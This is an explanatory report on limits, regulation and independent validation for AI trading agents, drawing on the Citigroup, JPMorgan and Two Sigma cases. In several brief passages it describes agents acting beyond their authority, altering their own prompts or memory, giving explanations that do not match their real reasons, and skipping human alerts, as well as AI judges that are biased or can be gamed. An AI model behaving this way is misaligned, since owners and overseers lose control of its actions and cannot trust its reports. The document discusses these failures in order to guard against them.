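Merrill reviewed its controls periodically. According to SEC Actions, the reviewers confirmed that the blocks worked but didn't consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. A better review would start from a plausible mistake, such as a missing multiplier, and check whether the limit would stop the resulting order.

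### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer made a unit error much like the missing multiplier. *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces the order through each control. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

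The trader checked the basket's value in one field on the screen. A data feed was down, so the software had replaced the index price with −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

The order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. The basket set off 711 warnings in one pop-up window that displayed 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down.

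| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual stocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Most of the value never reached the market, partly because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% from its previous close.

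Citigroup had no hard block in London on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. London's main dollar limit was $2 billion for each stock, about 12,000 times the intended order's average of $166,000 a stock, and most of the stocks in the faulty basket were under it. The FCA concluded that New York's block would have cancelled the entire order if London had had it.

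London did have a soft block on baskets above $100 million, but the block needed the missing market data. It displayed a warning that the total "cannot be found", which the trader could override like any other. An owner can avoid this failure by blocking an order whenever the limit can't be calculated. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends having substitute data ready, such as the last sale or the previous day's closing price, which would make such blocks less frequent.

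Another control had become too loose. It suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the orders.

The team responsible for monitoring the trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake by opening a separate risk system, which showed a growing short position of $800 million instead of a long position of about $1.1 billion. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, which could not show how an erroneous order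 would pass through all of them.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the error, the firm had introduced a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The new basket limit is still 69 times the order the trader meant to place. The same slip on a $500,000 order would create a basket of about $3.8 billion, which would be below the limit.

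### How tight should a limit be?

How high to set a limit depends on whether it is meant to catch blunders or to keep losses affordable. A missing multiplier makes a position 100 times too large, so a cap at ten times the agent's largest normal position would catch it and would rarely block a sound trade. A limit meant to keep losses affordable should depend on how much the owner can bear to lose, regardless of the agent's normal position size. If the owner can bear a loss of 10% of $3 million, the price-shock limit should be $300,000, even if the agent's trades would often exceed it.

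Tighter loss limits cause more false stops, in which the market has moved against the agent but the agent has made no mistake. The table shows how often false stops would happen to an account with $3 million of ordinary stock and no borrowing. It assumes normally distributed returns with no trend, and a program that checks the loss continuously.

| Daily loss limit | Stops a year at 20% volatility | Stops a year at 40% volatility |
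|---|---|---|
| 2% ($60,000) | 28 | 108 |
| 3% ($90,000) | 4 | 59 |
| 5% ($150,000) | 0.02 | 12 |

On half of the days when the loss reaches the limit, the stock recovers enough by the close to bring the loss back under it. An owner who checks only at the close would have half as many false stops but no protection during the day.

A 3% limit that seems reasonable in a calm market would stop the agent more than once a week if volatility doubled. The owner will then want to raise it, as Citigroup did in 2020. This is fine if the increase expires automatically. FINRA lists temporary increases that are never reversed among the faults it finds at brokers.

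Forced selling can cost more than a false stop. Suppose the $3 million account holds $6 million of stock, a leverage of 2, and the stock falls 20%. The holding is now worth $4.8 million and the equity is $1.8 million, so leverage has risen to 2.67 without a trade. To get back to 2, the account must sell $1.2 million of stock at the lower price. If the stock then returns to its old price, the limit will have cost the owner $300,000. Finder reports that members of the US Congress worry about agents trained on similar data making the same trades at once. Agents with the same stop level could similarly make forced selling worse, though nobody has tested this at scale.

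Stopping all orders can also lose money, because the agent can't adjust its hedges. If the stock rises by $5 while the agent can't trade, the correctly hedged options book loses about $80,000. If the agent can buy more shares after each $1 rise, the loss is about $15,000. A better response to a breach is to block any order that would increase the price-shock loss, calculated from the broker's positions, and allow any order that would reduce it.

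The owner can avoid some forced trades by restricting which option positions the agent can hold. For example, a rule could require the agent to buy a call with a strike of $110 for every $100 call it sells. Under the earlier assumptions, the purchased calls would cost about $12,400, though the market price would probably be higher. The options could then lose at most $782,000, whatever happens to the stock and even if trading halts.

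### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that it covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give customers direct access. They must set credit and capital thresholds, block erroneous or duplicate orders before they reach the market, and review these controls at least once a year.

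According to FINRA, some brokers set thresholds that make no sense for their business, as Merrill did, or exclude certain order types from their price checks. Others rely on a vendor's controls without understanding them. FINRA recommends adding limits based on a stock's average daily volume and testing whether the controls would stop a large order in a thinly traded stock.

The same report's page on AI agents warns that an agent may act beyond the user's intended authority. It suggests, but does not require, that FINRA's member firms consider where to require human approval and how to restrict what an agent can do. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that firms are beginning to explore. He adds that his observations create no new requirements and that the existing rules still apply.

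The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a regulation for investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue. It requires five controls on orders:

- price collars, which block orders too far from the market price
- a maximum value per order
- a maximum volume per order
- a limit on the number of messages sent to the venue
- a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat before a person has to re-enable it

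ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how ESMA expects firms to apply these controls. It followed a review that ESMA began after the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which happened during Citigroup's error. The briefing is not binding, but it closes several of the gaps described above. Hard blocks are mandatory, and a block that a trader can override doesn't count as one. Firms must apply value and volume limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm splits it into, so an agent can't avoid a cap by splitting its order. They should base their thresholds on data, record how often each one is triggered, and test them before use and after any event that suggests they aren't working.

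ESMA also says that when firms set their limits, they should allow for the full range of signals a model might produce, including those from generative AI. An order still falls under the algorithmic trading rules if an algorithm chose its price, quantity or timing, even if a person approved it. However, a system that only points out an opportunity to a trader is not algorithmic trading. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the EU's AI Act adds little for now because it doesn't classify trading as a high-risk use.

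### A retail customer's agent

None of these rules applies directly to a retail customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reproduces the American rule, which defines market access as access through being a member or subscriber of a trading venue. A retail customer is neither, so the duty falls on the broker, and the agent's orders have to pass the broker's controls.

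In the EU, responsibility for order controls depends on how the client connects to the market. ESMA says that a provider of direct electronic access is solely responsible for a client's compliance if the client isn't an investment firm. The provider must run its own controls on the client's orders, and only the provider may change those controls. An ordinary brokerage app usually doesn't count as direct access, because the broker handles the order. ESMA's briefing also assigns responsibility to a firm that executes orders generated by another participant's algorithm, which could be read to include a broker that executes an agent's orders. CMS finds it unclear how this would work, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. ESMA thinks even a broker outside RTS 6 should have controls against erroneous orders.

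The company that supplies the AI model may fall outside all of this. Finder reports that in June 2026, eight Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading. They were concerned that AI companies had built trading agents largely outside securities regulation.

A broker's limits also serve a different purpose from the owner's. The market access rule protects the broker, other market participants and the financial system, so a broker can comply while a customer loses everything. Margin requirements make customers hold enough money to support their positions, but they don't prevent such a loss either. For an uncovered at-the-money call on a stock, the standard US minimum margin is the premium plus 20% of the stock's value. That is about $2.23 million for the options book, so an account with $3 million could sell all 1,000 calls.

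The customer therefore has to set tighter limits. Finder recommends capping the size and value of orders and restricting the agent to named securities where the platform allows it. Webull has a mode that lets the agent watch the market but not trade. Keeping the agent in a dedicated account limits the loss to the account's balance only if the agent can't borrow or sell uncovered options. In the options book, a 33% overnight rise in the stock would cost more than the entire $3 million, and the owner would owe the broker the rest.

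## Independent validation before use and after every change

Outside limits reduce the damage a wrong risk figure can do, but someone still has to decide whether the system producing the figure is fit to use. Banks do this through model validation, in which people who did not build the model examine it before anyone relies on it and again when it changes. AI agents make validation harder because an agent can answer the same question differently on each run and its vendor can replace the underlying model. Agents also fall outside the model risk guidance that American bank regulators issued in April 2026.

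### What a validator examines

American guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, set the pattern for independent validation. As Ren and colleagues summarise it, staff independent of the developers judge whether a model's concept is sound, test the model before approving it, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with outcomes.

A validator reviewing the concept asks whether the method suits the positions. VaR computed from delta alone would be zero for the correctly hedged options book, so the validator should reject that method even if it is programmed correctly. Delta and gamma together work well a month before expiry, when they give $36,400, within 3% of full revaluation. But if the same calls had one trading day left and the agent had just hedged them, delta and gamma would give about $167,000, while full revaluation would give about $112,000.

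Testing should include deliberate faults. A validator can delete the multiplier from a copy of the position file and see whether the system stops or reports a VaR of $364. The AXA Rosenberg case showed that the test has to cover the whole chain, from the broker's data to the order.

Monitoring checks that the conditions behind the approval still hold. An agent approved for one-month options might start selling options that expire the same day, without any change to its code. The validator can compare the agent's risk calculations with outcomes using the backtests and daily profit-and-loss checks described earlier.

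Validation has to cover positions the agent hasn't taken yet, while a recalculation checks one figure on one day. Validation therefore relies more on judgement, and the choice of validator matters more.

### Who counts as independent

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

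A person can have one of these without the others. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the missing conversion had the expertise but lacked the standing to get it fixed. The Allfirst employee who checked John Rusnak's VaR looked independent on the organisation chart, but her data came from his computer.

Large banks usually separate the people who build and use a model from those who validate it, and have auditors check both. A small firm can't copy that structure. According to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the 2026 American guidance keeps the foundations of the earlier framework but is less prescriptive and more proportionate to risk. For a small firm, an outside reviewer or a colleague from another desk could probably do the validation. That person should choose the tests, get the data directly from the broker and earn nothing from the agent's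 profits.

Independent validation is harder for retail customers. They may lack the expertise to check the agent themselves, and the vendor, which has that expertise, is not independent because it is selling the product.

### What a sign-off should state

Someone who later has to decide whether an agent's approval still applies needs more than a record that it was approved. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, published a framework for its examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent and after a material change. The list includes what the agent is and isn't designed to do, who may start it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend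 it.

A sign-off for the options agent might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System approved | A named version of the AI model, with its prompt, tools, pricing library and settings |
| Permitted use | One-day VaR for hedged options on a single stock, with at least a week to expiry |
| Prohibited use | Ten-day VaR, or options whose contract terms have changed after a merger |
| Known weakness | Leaves out changes in volatility; a rise from 20% to 30% would cost the hedged book about $115,000 |
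| Condition | Positions and multipliers come from the broker, never from the agent's own file |
| Triggers for a new review | A change to any part of the approved system, a new type of position, or five exceptions in 250 days |
| End date | Twelve months after approval |
| Responsible person | The name of the validator, and of whoever accepted the known weakness |

The sign-off prohibits ten-day VaR because scaling up a one-day figure badly understates this book's risk, as shown earlier. The end date matters because some changes don't trigger a new validation. For example, the stock might become much less liquid while the agent and its positions stay the same.

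### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. Other traders called the trader responsible the London Whale because his trades were so large. Two 2013 reports, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and one by the bank's own management task force, explain how a new VaR model contributed to the loss.

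In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit, and the office hurried a new VaR model into use. The new model cut the office's VaR by about half, which ended the breach without reducing the positions. Over the first quarter, the portfolio's net notional grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

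The person who built the model had never built a VaR model before. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. To measure how much a credit spread (the extra yield on risky debt) had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values. It divided by their sum. For a spread that rises from 1.00% to 1.04%:

Intended calculation = 0.04 ÷ 1.02 = 3.92%

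Spreadsheet's calculation = 0.04 ÷ 2.04 = 1.96%

The formula made every move half as large as it should have been. The task force concluded that this probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. The office had wanted a new model because it thought the old one overstated the risk, so the formula may not account for the whole fall in VaR.

JPMorgan's independent Model Review Group approved the model after only limited backtesting, although it knew about the manual spreadsheets. The office was supposed to automate them but never did. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had sped up the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook such problems.

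The bank found the formula error after the losses had mounted, and returned to the old model in May. In April it had told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, but the corrected figure was $129 million. There were many warnings besides VaR, since the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. The Senate report put the loss at $6.2 billion or more, and regulators later fined the bank about $920 million.

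A reviewer could have caught this without finding the faulty cell. When a new model halves the measured risk of positions that haven't changed, someone should be able to name the assumption responsible. Suppose the options agent breaches its $40,000 limit with a VaR of $54,600, then proposes a new method that gives $27,300. The validator should run both methods on the same positions, and the old figure should count towards the limit until someone has explained the difference. JPMorgan reviewed its new model faster than usual, but a model change proposed during a breach is suspicious and needs a slower review.

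### Two Sigma and unauthorised changes

Approving a model does little good if someone can alter it afterwards. In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties over this weakness, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In its announcement, *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities in its Investment Models*, the agency describes how staff could change settings in the firm's live trading models.

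Employees at Two Sigma had recognised the problem by March 2019, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others about $165 million less. The firm repaid the $165 million. Unapproved models can produce good results, so an owner who investigates only losses would miss changes that led to gains.

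An AI agent has more settings to protect than a conventional model. Its behaviour depends on the prompt, the tools, the stored memory and the files it reads, and it may have permission to edit some of these. The owner can keep the approved versions where the agent has no write access, and have a separate program compare them with the running versions before each session. A hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file is enough to detect a change, but finding out what changed also requires a copy of the old file.

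An agent can still suggest improvements, such as the corrected position cap in Zhang's system. A validator would want the operator's approval on record, along with a test showing that the new cap blocks an oversized position.

### What the American guidance covers

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

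If a bank used the options agent, the guidance would cover the pricing library that calculates VaR, because the library is a model. It would arguably not cover the multiplication of 1,000 contracts by 100, which is simple arithmetic, or the agent that omits that step, which is agentic AI. The pricing library worked, and the error could arise in either of the other two places. The exclusion for simple arithmetic would probably not have exempted JPMorgan's spreadsheets, because they were part of a VaR model.

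The guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. The OCC (2026) announced that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the same but adds the word "alone". According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors can still criticise a bank if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

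In April the three agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December.

In the meantime, the OCC introduced its own framework for examiners on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. The OCC advises examiners to classify a system by the consequences of failure and by how much it can do without a person, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with drafting. Uses with serious consequences may call for more independent validation. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

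Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. It treats some principles of model risk management as "instructive" for AI, and lets the scope and frequency of validation vary with how unpredictable a system is and how often its vendor updates it. Banks should still expect questions, since examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

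### Britain and Canada

The British and Canadian texts use broader definitions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), has applied since May 2024. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could include an AI system that reads text and returns a judgement. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based calculations that materially affect decisions, even if those calculations aren't models.

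Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Institutions | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use internal models for capital | Federally regulated institutions, including insurers |
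| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Not excluded; depends on the general definition | Definition includes AI methods |

A bank in London that uses the options agent would have to consider the whole system when deciding what to validate. The same bank's American branch could validate the pricing library under the guidance and manage the agent under its general risk-management duty. None of the three texts covers a retail customer's agent or most hedge funds.

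### Should the American guidance have excluded agents?

One argument for the exclusion is that SR 11-7 was flawed. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people found it too prescriptive but unclear in important places. It was also designed for statistical models that return the same answer each time. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, and notes that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change. Another argument is that the technology is progressing quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for now, but he thinks banks must still address the risks.

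The American Banker article nevertheless objects that regulators removed a framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 followed a financial crisis in which banks relied on models that received too little independent challenge and underestimated how many losses could occur together. Agents could repeat the problem in a new form, because an error in one agent's output can spread through a whole process when other agents use that output as input. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have also asked Congress to go in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

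The objection is the stronger argument. Unpredictable outputs are a good reason to drop tests that assume a fixed answer, but a bank can still name an independent reviewer, write down the permitted uses and review the system again after a change. The November framework includes versions of all three, which suggests that regulators could have written something similar in April. However, the framework covers only banks that the OCC examines, and it isn't binding. Nobody has shown that broader rules lead to better validation of agents, either. Canada's guideline isn't yet in force, and SS1/23 came out before banks had much experience with agents.

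### Different answers to the same question

Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind existing oversight of trading systems: the logic of a decision is written down, the system's state is the firm's own reconciled book, and an approved version behaves the same way until someone deliberately changes it. Agents break all three because their free-text explanations may not reflect the real cause of a trade, they keep their own memories, and they can make different decisions on identical inputs.

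In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) measured how consistently agents handle the same case. He analysed 2,957 runs of twelve model configurations on two sets of invented cases. In one set, the agent had to escalate, dismiss or investigate a suspicious transaction; in the other, it had to fix, escalate or quarantine faulty financial data. Each configuration handled each case three or eight times, and a case counted as consistent only if every run matched. The table gives some of the results.

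| Configuration | Task | Runs per case | Same decision every time | Same sequence of tools every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Transactions | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Transactions | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini Flash | Faulty data | 3 | 94% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Faulty data | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Faulty data | 3 | 64% | 20% |

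A different sequence may be harmless if the agent only looks things up in another order. But in one case, where the data contained a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined it in all three runs and called the tool that alerts a person in only one. Comparing only the decisions would have shown perfect agreement. On the options book, an agent might similarly find in all three runs that the hedge is too small, but get that report to the owner in only one.

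The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved trading. Khatchadourian left out an earlier portfolio task because its totals and labels were inconsistent. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer. Consistent decisions can also be wrong, since an agent that always omits the multiplier would score 100%.

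The test was also easier for configurations with three runs per case than for those with eight. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, all three runs agree 73% of the time, but all eight agree only 43% of the time.

A validator can use the same arithmetic to work out how many times to repeat a test. Suppose an agent omits the multiplier in 5% of runs, independently each time.

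Chance that 3 runs miss the error = 0.95³ ≈ 86%

Chance that 59 runs miss the error = 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5%

The validator needs 299 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of runs. Checking them takes a lot of work if a person has to read each answer, but little if code compares a single number with the correct VaR.

For these repetitions, the validator should save the broker's data and give the agent the same copy each time. Otherwise, a new price might change the answer. The validator also needs a rule for requests that have no saved response, because the agent may take a different path and ask for other data. The simulated account has to be reset between runs, or the second run will start with the first run's trades.

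### When the vendor changes the model

Companies that host AI models update them, so the version running may not be the one that passed review. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) that a financial firm should treat a new model as a controlled change, even if it scores better on benchmarks. The new model may refuse different requests, use tools less reliably or respond differently to the same prompt. They recommend rerunning cases the old system handled correctly, its known failures and the highest-risk scenarios. A new prompt, tool definition or safety filter should trigger the same tests.

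The validator has to compare results case by case. Suppose the old version passes 184 of 200 stored cases and the new one passes 190. The new version might have fixed ten failures and introduced four. If one of the four is the missing multiplier, the owner should keep the old version despite its lower total.

This works only if the owner can stay on the old version while testing the new one. Some vendors let customers stay on ("pin") a dated version for a time. If the vendor doesn't, the owner can run a short set of tests every morning and block trading when an answer changes. Daily tests would catch large changes but miss rare ones, for the reason given above.

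An updated agent can also appear to have improved in tests on old market data only because its training data covers more of the test period. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios, their returns per unit of volatility, fell by 51% to 62% when the agents were tested on periods after the models' training data ended.

### Testing beliefs, forecasts and actions separately

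Dixon proposes dividing an agent's work into stages and validating each one. The agent observes the market, forms beliefs about its current state, forecasts what will happen, acts, and produces a result that is more or less useful to its owner. Each stage has its own test:

| Stage | Test | Possible failure on the options book |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Do events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time? | The agent puts a takeover bid at 1% when the true chance is 10% |
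| Forecast | Do forecasts match later results? | The VaR is too low although the beliefs behind it are right |
| Action | Do the decisions beat a simple rule? | The agent forecasts the loss correctly but buys too few shares |
| Objective | Is the agent pursuing what its owner wants? | The agent maximises premium income when the owner wants small losses |

This makes it easier to decide what to repair. If the belief is wrong, a better hedging rule won't help much.

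Dixon also warns about the categories an agent uses to describe the market. An agent with a single category for "inflation shock" can't distinguish rising prices in a growing economy from rising prices in a shrinking one. Better-calibrated probabilities would not fix that, so a validator should question the categories before testing the probabilities.

In his portfolio test, Dixon removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed. The Sharpe ratio was 1.43 with past returns alone and 1.60 with a wider set of market signals. Directly adding economic data lowered it to 1.46, while adding the AI model's beliefs about the economy raised it to 1.68. Dixon concludes that the beliefs improved the decisions.

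The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The agent's beliefs were poorly calibrated, as described earlier, and the gain in Sharpe ratio, from 1.60 to 1.68, is small. A Sharpe ratio measured over about a year and a half has a standard error of roughly 0.8. The difference between the strategies is less noisy because they held overlapping assets, but 0.08 could still easily be luck. A portfolio with equal amounts of each asset also grew faster than the agent's, by 23.1% a year compared with 15.9%, though with larger swings.

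A validator would also question the published figures. The equal-weight portfolio and a "risk parity" portfolio, which should hold less of the more volatile assets, have identical results to four decimal places. That should almost never happen with a mix of technology shares, gold and government bonds. The length of the test is also unclear. Two years of data, less a stated 252-day lookback, leave about twelve months, but the reported growth rates and final values imply seventeen. An independent reader with a calculator can find such discrepancies in a few minutes. Both may have innocent explanations, and Dixon's framework doesn't depend on these figures.

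### Why a benchmark score is not a validation

Payzun and colleagues argue that a firm should never approve a financial AI system on a high benchmark score alone. A benchmark tests a model on fixed questions, but the system a firm uses also retrieves data, calls tools, keeps logs and passes difficult cases to people. Payzun and colleagues would have validators examine the system's data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation, then approve it, approve it with conditions, or reject it.

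Their position paper draws on experience of validating such systems and includes no experiment. But Bek and colleagues' results support their position, because models' risk scores depended heavily on the agent framework. Similarly, a 90% score on Yousefi and colleagues' written problems is a reason to consider a model, but it does not show whether the agent reads the multiplier from the broker's file.

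Average scores can also hide serious failures. An agent that gets 99 ordinary positions right and one large options position wrong scores 99%, but its owner may lose most of the account. Payzun and colleagues recommend reporting the worst failures and the results for each category. For a trading agent, it would also make sense to weight each failure by the dollars at risk.

### AI systems as validators

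Repeating every test 59 times after every update is a lot of work, but an AI system could do much of it by writing test cases, running them overnight and reading logs that no person has time to read. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that works only from records it can't change and cites a record for every statement. This agent wouldn't rely on the trading agent's own explanation, but its value is unproven.

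Finding the cause of a failure is still difficult for automated methods. On one benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed multi-agent runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A firm could learn that its hedging agent was at fault and still not know whether the agent had misread the position, the price or the limit.

Payzun and colleagues list nineteen weaknesses of AI judges, which grade another system's answers. Judges may favour longer or more confident answers, prefer answers from their own model family, or give a different score when the wording of the prompt changes. Several judges can also agree because they miss the same errors, as the earlier evidence on shared errors suggests. In Guan and colleagues' test, the small model used as a judge accepted most of the agents' wrong answers.

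An owner can measure a validator's reliability before trusting it, for example by planting a known error in 50 of 100 risk reports and counting how many errors the validator finds and how many sound reports it rejects. The planted errors should include a missing multiplier, a reversed sign and a correct figure compared with the wrong limit. The owner should retest the validator when its vendor updates it.

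AI validators are most useful for finding faults, because a person or ordinary code can confirm a reported fault. If an AI validator reports that the account's notional is 100 times the agent's figure, the owner can check the broker's statement in a minute. A report of no faults is much harder to check, so it shouldn't count as approval by itself.

Developers could also resubmit a system until an AI validator approves it. Suppose the validator wrongly approves a faulty system 20% of the time, and a developer submits the same system five times.

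Chance of at least one approval = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had to pressure human reviewers, who could have refused and would have remembered earlier attempts. An AI validator that starts fresh each time has no memory of earlier submissions, so the software that runs it should record every submission and verdict where the developer can't delete them. Whoever signs the approval should first read any earlier rejections.
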